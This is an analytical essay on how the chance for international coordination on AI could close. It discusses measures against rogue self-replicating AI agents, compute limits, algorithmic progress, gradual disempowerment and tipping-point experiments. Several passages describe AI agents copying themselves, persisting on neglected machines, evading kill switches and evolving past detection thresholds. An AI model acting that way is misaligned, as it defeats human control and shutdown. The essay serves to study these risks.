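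One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground, creating electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulses might do more harm to power grids than to computers, and people would need those grids in order to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

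Another measure is to shut down the internet so that copies can't spread or work together. There is no single switch for this. The US government could try to stop the largest networks from carrying traffic, but many are based abroad. It might more easily disable the top level of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run it have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

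Physical disconnection would be more thorough, but it would have to deal with more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Closing the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic without ending it. Any shutdown would also leave existing copies running, and people would have to find and stop them without the internet.

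The last option is to use other software against the rogue AI. Vermeer considers two kinds. "Digital vermin" would break into machines, multiply and keep adapting, using up the computing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find and delete the rogue AI. Governments could give hunters whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that has to scavenge for machines. But a tightly controlled hunter might lose, and giving it enough freedom to win might let it escape control too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative.

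The study concludes that existing tools may not be effective, which makes prevention and advance planning more important. This supports the view that a sufficiently capable population of agents would be a point of no return, but it is much weaker evidence about less capable populations. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which defenders would try first. The study also suggests that governments could coordinate many local responses if they had planned together beforehand, so whether the point of no return has passed may depend partly on how well they prepared.

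Preparation would include finding out who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need because it shaped the international response. Officials who blame a rival state for what a rogue AI has done may lose the cooperation they need to stop it.

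AI companies are building their own emergency shutdown systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Even a working kill switch inside one company is little use against copies running elsewhere.

### Models that automate AI research

A model that can do AI research without people might end the chance to coordinate even if it never spreads or attacks anyone. Barnett expects especially strong incentives to build such models, since their danger is less obvious than that of a model that can design a weapon.

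Limits on AI research would weaken first. The draft agreement relies on interviewing the few people who have the relevant skills, which doesn't help if the researchers are copies of a model. Limits on training would then weaken too, as automated research reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model. At a threefold reduction each year, the low end of the estimates Barnett cites, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²² in about four years. If automated research made progress five times as fast, the same reduction would take about ten months.

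The change could be abrupt if improvements in AI lead to further improvements. Suppose each gain in a model's research ability leads to a further gain k times as large. With k = 0.5, an initial improvement of 10% eventually adds up to 20%. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit in this simple model. The threshold at k = 1 works like R = 1, except that one company could cross it inside its own data centres.

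The threshold may not be so sharp, because companies automate research one task at a time, and the tasks that still need people can hold up the rest. Experiments also need many chips, so governments that monitored large clusters could still slow automated research. Monitoring would help much less if the model were public and small clusters were enough for useful work. Barnett also notes that nobody knows how to measure whether a model is capable enough to start such a process, so governments could miss the threshold even if it were sharp.

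### The case against a sudden close

The most direct argument against sharp thresholds is that developers improve models in small steps. If so, the first agents to sustain themselves would have an R only slightly above 1. At R = 1.1, a single escaped copy and its descendants die out 82% of the time, and defenders need to cut R by only about 9% to bring it down to 1.

But some steps are large. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the success rate of Anthropic's models in the tests by Air and colleagues rose fivefold, from 16% to 81%. If R rose in proportion, one new model would take a population's R from 0.3 to 1.5. Most of the increase came at the final stage, which was getting the copied model to respond after starting it. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 6 of the 26 cases that reached this stage, and Opus 4.6 in 29 of 34. When a task has many stages, fixing the weakest can greatly raise the success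 rate, even if the model has improved only moderately overall.

Weak agents might also spread without doing much harm, as Barnett accepts. They would probably run on neglected machines, because the owners of expensive AI chips notice when someone else is using them. Stronger models could help defenders find and repair the weaknesses that such agents exploit, but the repairs may be slow, since many hospitals, factories and public offices already leave well-known weaknesses open for years. Even so, R could be above 1 while the coordination window is still open, because a population confined to old office computers would not stop the United States and China from inspecting large data centres.

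Early, weak populations would also give cloud companies and other providers practice in removing them. Air and colleagues list several signs that a copying agent leaves, including large file transfers and unusual GPU use, although legitimate AI work produces many of the same signs. If providers only wipe a machine, an agent can occupy it again. In the simplest model, a population with an initial R of 1.5 then settles at a third of the vulnerable machines, where each copy just replaces itself. If providers also fix the weakness that let the agent in, the supply of vulnerable machines shrinks until the population dies out.

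This works only if defenders learn faster than the agents adapt. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) shows that small language models can in principle reproduce and evolve, with selection improving them and fitting them to narrow niches. So a population that starts below the threshold might evolve past it. Suppose ten copies with R = 0.9 produce 90 more before dying out, and each new copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a variant with R = 1.5. The chance that such a variant appears and persists is then about 5%.

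Hintze also found that selection favours models that mutate less. Unlike organisms, language models can stop mutating altogether, which may limit how far they evolve. Large models can't yet feasibly reproduce by teaching their offspring, but they can still spread as exact copies, as models did in the Palisade tests. Exact copies don't vary, so selection can't act on them, and they would have to adapt by changing their plans and tools instead.

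Published weights make the threshold even less sharp, because people can keep launching new agents. Suppose they launch ten a week, each copy lasts a week on average, and R is 0.9. The number of running copies would level off at about 100, even though none of the launches became self-sustaining. At R = 0.5 it would level off at about 20, and at R = 0.99 at about 1,000. If R rose slowly, defenders could therefore see the threshold approaching by counting running copies. But after a sudden jump to 0.99, the count would take several years to approach 1,000, so defenders would at first see a reassuringly low number.

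## Gradual erosion: spreading hardware, cheaper training and growing dependence

Governments could also lose their chance to coordinate on AI gradually, without any model leaking or any agent escaping.

Barnett sorts the fifteen ways of losing the option to restrain AI into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
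|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subverted chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips | |
| Training thresholds | | Training across many small clusters; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new paradigms and longer inference |
| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs without people |
| Politics | Company influence; refusal of verification; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | |

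Everything in the last column is technical. Researchers won't forget a cheaper way to train a model, and nobody can recall published weights. Political losses look easier to repair, and Barnett rates three of the five as reversible. A government that turns inspectors away this year can admit them next year. Barnett cites as precedent the START nuclear arms treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

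But a reversible loss can lead to an irreversible one. Barnett also marks which losses can cause others, and eight of the fifteen can lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. One of the eight is states' refusal to accept verification, so a government that drops its refusal has to do so before somebody trains that model.

The ratings are rough. For example, Barnett rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible.

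### Spreading hardware

Most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which are easy to find. An agreement could still fail, because its success depends on the number of chips inspectors miss, not the share. If the world had ten million AI chips and inspectors missed 1% of them, those 100,000 chips would be enough for a frontier training run if someone could gather or link them. Smuggling adds to the number missed, and new chip-making plants beyond today's few would make production harder to track.

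The prospect of an agreement could also speed up the spread of hardware. Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that they may not want inspectors to count the chips in their military data centres.

### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so they need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, though much of it comes from better data.

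Suppose a model takes N chips to train today, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year. With the same chips and the same training time, the run needs N/gᵗ chips after t years. One chip is enough when gᵗ = N, which gives

t = log N / log g.

Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 for g, the factor by which the number of chips needed for a given training run falls each year. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one after about 10.5 years if g is 3, or after about 2.8 years if g is 60.

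Chips also improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study of where efficiency gains come from, puts hardware gains under Moore's law at a factor of 32 per decade, or about 1.4 per year. Combining this with the slower rate shortens 10.5 years to about eight.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A compute threshold could end that growth at once, but it wouldn't stop training from getting cheaper, so the draft agreement also restricts research.

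### Why the estimates differ so much

Published estimates span a wider range than Barnett's. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, the 100,000-chip run would fit on one chip in five years.

One cause is too little data. To estimate the rate, researchers need to know each model's compute, capability and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models reach the top of most tests too quickly for any one test to cover a long period. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10, and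 called the method "quite unreliable".

Statistical models can make better use of the data, but they require more assumptions. Ho admits that one of his papers treated all companies as having equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower.

Researchers also measure different kinds of progress. Some ask how fast the frontier would advance if compute stayed the same. Others measure catch-up progress, which is how much less compute a developer needs to reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Catch-up can be faster because a developer can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

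The figure of 60 times a year is an estimate of catch-up from Scher (2025), *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. Scher, who also led the work on the draft agreement, used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each level of capability had fallen. The average across levels, using subjective weights, was a 57-fold fall per year, but the median was 16-fold. The estimate was almost 30,000-fold per year for one level and about twofold for another.

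A commenter objected that the results were too scattered for the method to be reliable, and blamed two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute. Scher dropped both and still got 44 times by the weighted average and 16 by the median. The commenter conceded the point about the two models but still considered the method unreliable. Scher doesn't treat 60 as the best estimate either, and expects about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

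The right rate for the coordination window depends on whether a dangerous model already exists. If one does, others can learn from its outputs, and catch-up progress determines how soon they can match it cheaply. If none exists, the slower estimates are probably a better guide because there is no dangerous model to copy, although rivals could still use distillation to get most of the way to one.

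### Gains that shrink with the run

The formula also assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, but many improvements don't. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient.

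*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found strong evidence for such effects. Most of the gains it measured came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture that modern language models use, and those gains grew with scale. It estimates total gains of about 3,360-fold at the frontier over roughly a decade, but perhaps only 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Ho notes, however, that the largest experiments used only about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the frontier figure involves a long extrapolation.

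If this is right, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall more slowly as the run got smaller, and it would take longer than the formula predicts for one chip to be enough. The delay would probably be much shorter than the figure of 20 suggests, because a single H100 running at half its peak speed for 100 days performs about 4 × 10²¹ operations, hundreds of thousands of times more than 10¹⁶.

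Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also measured slow progress in small runs. They trained models with each year's published methods and data from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. They also left out the training that follows pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text), and much recent progress has come from that later training.

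Older sources tend to fall near the bottom of Barnett's range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply algorithmic progress of roughly 3 to 4 times a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. The International AI Safety Report gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study.

### Faster progress in 2026

Newer evidence points to faster progress. Magic, a small American AI company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it used about 50 times less training compute to match the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open model, at predicting text. (A base model has been through pretraining only.) DeepSeek's run used nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, almost ten times the limit in the draft agreement. Magic's used about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $500,000.

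Under the draft, then, a model that would have been banned would instead need only approval. It could also be trained in secret. Ignoring memory limits, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep without inspection would take about 38 years to complete DeepSeek's training run, but only seven or eight months to complete Magic's.

Magic's model did worse than DeepSeek's on a set of competition mathematics problems. It scored 31% after a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. DeepSeek's finished model, which had presumably practised far more, scored 65%. But a second Magic model, trained with about a sixth of DeepSeek's compute, scored 72%. Magic's result compares two developers, so it doesn't show how fast the compute needed for training falls each year, but it does show how much a company can reduce it by concentrating on efficiency.

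Progress in pretraining seems to have sped up at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the company's figures for loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. On one fixed test, OpenAI's logarithmic measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

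This doesn't mean that efficiency is growing seven times as fast, since loss also falls when a company uses more compute. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. A LessWrong user offers a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump is mostly a one-time catch-up and would be a poor basis for a forecast.

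### Limits on ever smaller clusters

The table applies the formula to a run that needs 100,000 H100s today, and includes the draft agreement's limit of 16 for unmonitored clusters.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Years until 1,000 chips are enough | Until 16 are enough | Until one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small runs | 7.3 | 14 | 18 |
| 3 times | Low end in Barnett | 4.2 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
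| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 times | Scher's forecast | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 60 times | High end in Barnett | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Enforcement gets harder long before the point shown in the last column. As training gets cheaper, governments must lower the compute threshold, and a lower threshold bans more harmless projects along with the dangerous ones. They must also monitor smaller clusters, and there are many more of those.

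Suppose the world has 20 clusters of about 100,000 chips, 200 of 10,000, 2,000 of 1,000 and 20,000 of 100, and each cluster needs five inspectors. Monitoring only the largest would take 100 inspectors. Monitoring everything down to 1,000 chips would take about 11,000, and down to 100 chips about 111,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how an agreement can remain enforceable in principle while the number of inspectors it needs rises a thousandfold. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks tenfold roughly every two years.

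Inspections would also become more intrusive. A few technology companies own the largest clusters, but universities, hospitals or small firms might own clusters of a hundred chips. Once a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, inspectors would have to search people's homes, and Barnett thinks compute-based limits would probably become infeasible at that point.

Developers can also train a model across small clusters connected over the internet, a method called distributed training. By the same arithmetic, 40 clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five weeks if the distance between them didn't slow training. In practice it would slow training somewhat, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and Barnett cites one group that trained a model with 72 billion parameters this way. Governments could respond by limiting the memory in unmonitored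 clusters, or by having internet providers look for the data traffic that such training produces, though a skilled group might disguise that traffic.

If governments stopped trusting chip monitoring altogether, their last resort would be to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. That would be easy to verify but would mean giving up the benefits of existing AI.

Limits on research would slow this down. If they cut the yearly gain from tenfold to twofold, it would take almost 17 years, rather than five, until one chip is enough. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some such limits to keep up any restraint for more than a few months. The rules might be hard to write, though. If most gains come from better data, as Patel and Han found, they would have to cover people who select and clean text as well as those who invent algorithms.

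### Dependence, influence and habit

As enforcement becomes more expensive, governments need more political will to fund it, and that will may be eroding too. The most direct cause is economic, because restraining AI does more immediate harm as businesses, armies and households come to rely on it. Investors also build data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, so they would lose money even from a halt that left every existing model running. Such a halt would spare people who only use AI, which is part of the reason Barnett recommends it.

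Voters may also oppose limits on AI because they like it. It could take over dangerous work, help doctors find treatments, or become a companion. But they may like it less if it takes their jobs or helps criminals rob them. Barnett rates dependence and public support as difficult to reverse, the same rating as for lost chips.

AI companies have strong reasons to oppose restraint and are gaining the money and political connections to do so. Barnett argues that they select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from building it. They can lobby and use their own models to influence opinion. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms AI companies received at the White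 House in September as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Still, some of the same companies now ask for limits, and a later government could regulate companies that an earlier one indulged. That makes Barnett's "reversible" rating for company influence plausible, at least while governments don't depend on those companies to function.

Habit increases dependence more slowly. People tend to compare the present with last year rather than with a fixed starting point. Suppose voters object only if the share of official decisions made by AI rises by more than five percentage points in a year. At four points a year, the share would grow from 10% to 50% in a decade without voters objecting.

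Competition could reinforce the habit. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied patterns in real AI use that can leave people with less control over their judgements and actions. They expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from those values even though people are still involved.

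### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest version of this worry. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI seeks power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, cultures and states need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reason to treat people tolerably well. As AI replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, AI may give states unprecedented influence over culture, which could make it harder for people to coordinate and resist. The researchers believe this loss of influence could be permanent, and could even lead to human extinction. They add that making each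 AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

If they are right, governments could pass the soft point of no return and lose the chance to coordinate while people still hold every public office.

The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out the opposition it would provoke. Workers who lose their jobs can strike, vote or riot, and politicians can build careers on their anger. Citing the historian Roland, Jedlička says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Fear of advanced AI could also transform politics before the AI exists, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank.

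The sudden shift of opinion in September 2026 fits this view better than it fits a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they claim that AI would weaken it. People may also notice too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of control over military systems might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance but much weaker ones to expect it to succeed. Resistance might also take the form of conflict between countries, and a war between the United States and China would make an agreement harder to reach.

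### Decisive and accumulative risk

In Jedlička's summary, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk is an abrupt disaster, such as a very capable AI seizing control. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that gradually weaken political and economic systems until a further shock brings them down. Kasirzadeh's main scenario combines manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

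Kulveit and colleagues focus mainly on who holds power, while Kasirzadeh focuses on how much damage a society can absorb. The distinction matters for coordination because governments usually respond to large, visible events. If every harm is small, none may be serious enough to justify an international agreement, yet each leaves governments a little less able to negotiate one.

Jedlička objects to this account because societies notice harm and try to repair it. Whether damage keeps accumulating depends on how fast they repair it. Suppose AI adds 10 units of damage each year and institutions repair 20% of the total each year. The damage levels off at 50 units, where they repair 10 units a year. If AI also weakens the institutions, so that they repair only 10%, the damage levels off at 100 units. Kasirzadeh's scenario therefore requires harms that outpace repair or undermine the ability to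 repair, not just a steady supply of small harms. AI-driven disinformation and loss of trust could plausibly undermine that ability.

### Forces in the other direction

Governments can also get better at enforcing limits. Engineers are working on chips that report their own location and on ways to tell training from inference without reading a company's data. Barnett says these tools must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attack by a hostile state, but they can improve while training gets cheaper. Inspectors can already use satellite images and power supply records to look for large data centres, including some at sites they can't enter. Governments could also keep chips from spreading by encouraging small buyers to rent computing over the internet instead of owning hardware.

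These tools work best on large sites, so they would keep a ban on frontier training enforceable for longer than a ban on models that need only a few chips. Losing track of small clusters may matter less if defences improve too. A model that could break into most hospital computer systems in 2026 might do almost no harm in 2030, if their software has been repaired by then. This is less reassuring for biological weapons, because weaknesses in the human body are harder to fix than weaknesses in software.

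Governments might also find a limit that algorithmic progress doesn't erode. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A limit on loss would apply to the finished base model however little compute it took, so nobody would have to lower the limit as training became more efficient. But it would help only where inspectors could test the model, so it wouldn't reveal a hidden run on a small cluster.

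Loss also fails to capture many gains in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published matching figures for Anthropic and welcomed work on shared measures, but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss would therefore not have restricted most of the company's progress in that period.

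Political concern can grow even as enforcement gets harder. So far, it has produced little cooperation between the two leading countries. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down calls for cooperation in October 2026, despite progress at the summit with Xi. But if dangers become more obvious as models improve, political will to coordinate could rise for years.

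The overall chance of an agreement could then rise before it falls. Suppose there is a 90% chance today that governments could enforce limits but only a 10% chance that they would want to. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 9%. In five years the figures might be 50% and 40%, which gives 20%. In ten years they might be 10% and 80%, which gives 8%. A government that looked only at the first five years would conclude that waiting had improved its chances.

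## How slow change can end in sudden loss, and what hidden thresholds do to cooperation

The chance to coordinate on AI could erode gradually and still end suddenly, because a steady cause can have an abrupt effect. Ecologists have studied such tipping points in lakes, reefs and forests. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a tipping point in the usual way, as a state in which a slight change in conditions can greatly alter the whole system.

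### How a lake tips

In *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) describe what happens when people add nutrients such as phosphorus to a shallow lake. For years the water stays almost as clear as before. Then the nutrients pass a critical level, the water turns cloudy, and most of the underwater plants disappear.

The change is abrupt because each state maintains itself. Plants hold down the sediment and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to grow. Once the plants are gone, fish eat those animals and stir up the mud, so the water stays cloudy.

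A lake's nutrients often have to fall far below their level just before the collapse for the water to clear. This is called hysteresis. The lake collapses at one nutrient level and recovers at a lower one, so its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and they returned only when phosphorus was lower than it had been when they disappeared.

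A simple model from the same paper shows how this works. Let x be the cloudiness of the water:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·xᵖ/(xᵖ + hᵖ).

Here a is the inflow of nutrients and b is the rate at which they leave. The last term is recycling within the lake, which rises steeply once x passes h. If b, r and h are all 1 and p is 8, the lake turns cloudy when a rises above 0.66 and clears only when a falls below 0.39. When a is 0.66, a tiny further increase more than doubles x, from about 0.77 to 1.64. But if recycling is weak enough, each value of a has only one stable state and the lake changes smoothly, as deep lakes may do.

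Slow damage can also leave a system vulnerable without visibly changing it. Heavy fishing removed many of the fish that ate algae on Caribbean reefs, and sea urchins took over that role. After a hurricane damaged the reefs in 1981, the coral began to grow back. Disease then killed most of the urchins, and algae overgrew the reefs. The disease probably did so much harm because fishing had already removed the fish that could have controlled the algae. Similarly, a diplomatic crisis might end an AI agreement that would have survived it five years earlier.

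### An agreement that tips

Suppose governments join an AI agreement only if they expect at least 70% of the others to take part, but stay in as long as at least 40% do. Such a gap is plausible because members have already paid for inspections and adapted their industries, while a state outside the agreement may have built data centres that it would have to open to inspectors if it joined.

| Participation | Members | Non-members |
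|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Stay | Join |
| 40% to 69% | Stay | Stay out |
| Below 40% | Leave | Stay out |

Suppose 60 of 100 states belong to an agreement. Over several years, governments leave one at a time for domestic reasons, and participation falls to 50% and then 40%. None of these departures prompts another, so the agreement looks robust. Then one more departure brings participation to 39%, and the 39 remaining members leave too.

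Diplomats then try to rebuild the agreement. They convince every government that participation will return to 60%, a level at which the agreement once held steady. No government joins, because each will do so only if it expects participation of at least 70%.

A temporary push could work better. Ecologists have restored some cloudy lakes by temporarily removing most of the fish, and the water stayed clear afterward if nutrient levels were not too high. Similarly, if an inducement raised expected participation above 70%, governments could later withdraw the inducement without losing the new members. Negotiators could also write a treaty that takes effect only once 70% of states have signed, so no government risks restraining itself almost alone.

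The collapse is this abrupt because every state follows the same rule. If governments differ widely in how many partners they need, each departure might prompt only half a further departure on average, so ten initial departures would lead to twenty in total. If each prompts one or more on average, the agreement unravels, much as a population of AI agents grows once R exceeds 1.

### Early-warning signals

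Governments could safely wait longer if tipping points were reliably preceded by warning signs. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* why some might be. Near a tipping point, the forces that return a system to normal weaken, so it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each measurement then resembles the previous one more closely, and the effects of successive disturbances accumulate.

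In the simplest version, a system's deviation from normal, y, changes from one period to the next as

yₙ₊₁ = αyₙ + σεₙ,

where ε is random noise, σ is its strength, and α is the share of each deviation that remains a period later. The variance of y is σ²/(1 − α²). If α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1. A system may also "flicker", switching briefly to its other state and back before it switches for good.

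Researchers have found such warning signals in real systems. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), one team gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web. Signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (2024), Dakos, Boulton and colleagues found that most early warnings performed well in most of the case studies they reviewed.

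But a study that looks only at systems known to have tipped can't show how often the signals give false alarms. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes, including records with no tipping point. Most signals did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92% of the monthly records that were approaching a tipping point but correctly cleared only 20% of the others. If one record in ten is about to tip, an alarm from that model raises the probability from 10% to only about 11%. Tipping points were also uncommon. Only four of the 18 records (two per lake) fitted the full pattern with hysteresis.

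Some collapses give no warning signal. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) explain that a random shock can push a system over before it gets near its tipping point. Conditions can also change faster than the system can adjust, or an outside event can change them suddenly.

Publishing a dangerous model's weights would be an abrupt event of this kind. A slow loss of political support might produce warning signals, such as talks that take longer to resume after each quarrel, but analysts would need many quarrels to detect a trend. People also react to warnings. Scheffer and colleagues note that when traders discover a predictable pattern in financial markets, they exploit it until it disappears. A government that expected an AI agreement to fail might likewise leave early and hasten its failure.

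### The Barrett and Dannenberg experiments

Governments might know that a threshold exists but not where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how such uncertainty affects cooperation. They had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten, without telling them it was about climate change.

Each student received €31, of which €20 was a reserve they couldn't spend. With the other €11 they could buy chips for a common pool: up to ten at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum, €15 in the basic version. Before choosing what to give, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

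Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed. The size of the loss was uncertain for half the groups of each kind.

| Threshold | Loss per person | Average chips given by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
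| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Both failures with a known threshold happened because one member gave far less than they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of the 20 groups gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four had at most a 20% chance of avoiding it, and all four lost. The 20 groups had pledged about 155 chips on average, more than the groups that knew the threshold, but gave only about half of that. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

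### Why a hidden threshold brings back free-riding

The payoffs explain these results. When the threshold is 150, each member can give 15 chips for €6. If everyone does, each ends up with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody gives anything. A member who gives nothing while the other nine give their share saves €6 but loses €15.75, so cheating loses money. Everyone giving nothing is also stable, because one member can't reach the threshold alone. The members therefore face a coordination problem, in which they need enough trust in each other to choose the better of two stable outcomes. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that under these conditions the threat of catastrophe is enough to enforce an agreement.

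If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range reduces the risk of loss by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. A selfish player won't spend €1 to gain €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the group. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back even though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

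The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold makes another chip not worth buying. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range w chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That covers the €1 price only if w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction in 50 groups of ten students.

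| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Members who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Can decide the outcome | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

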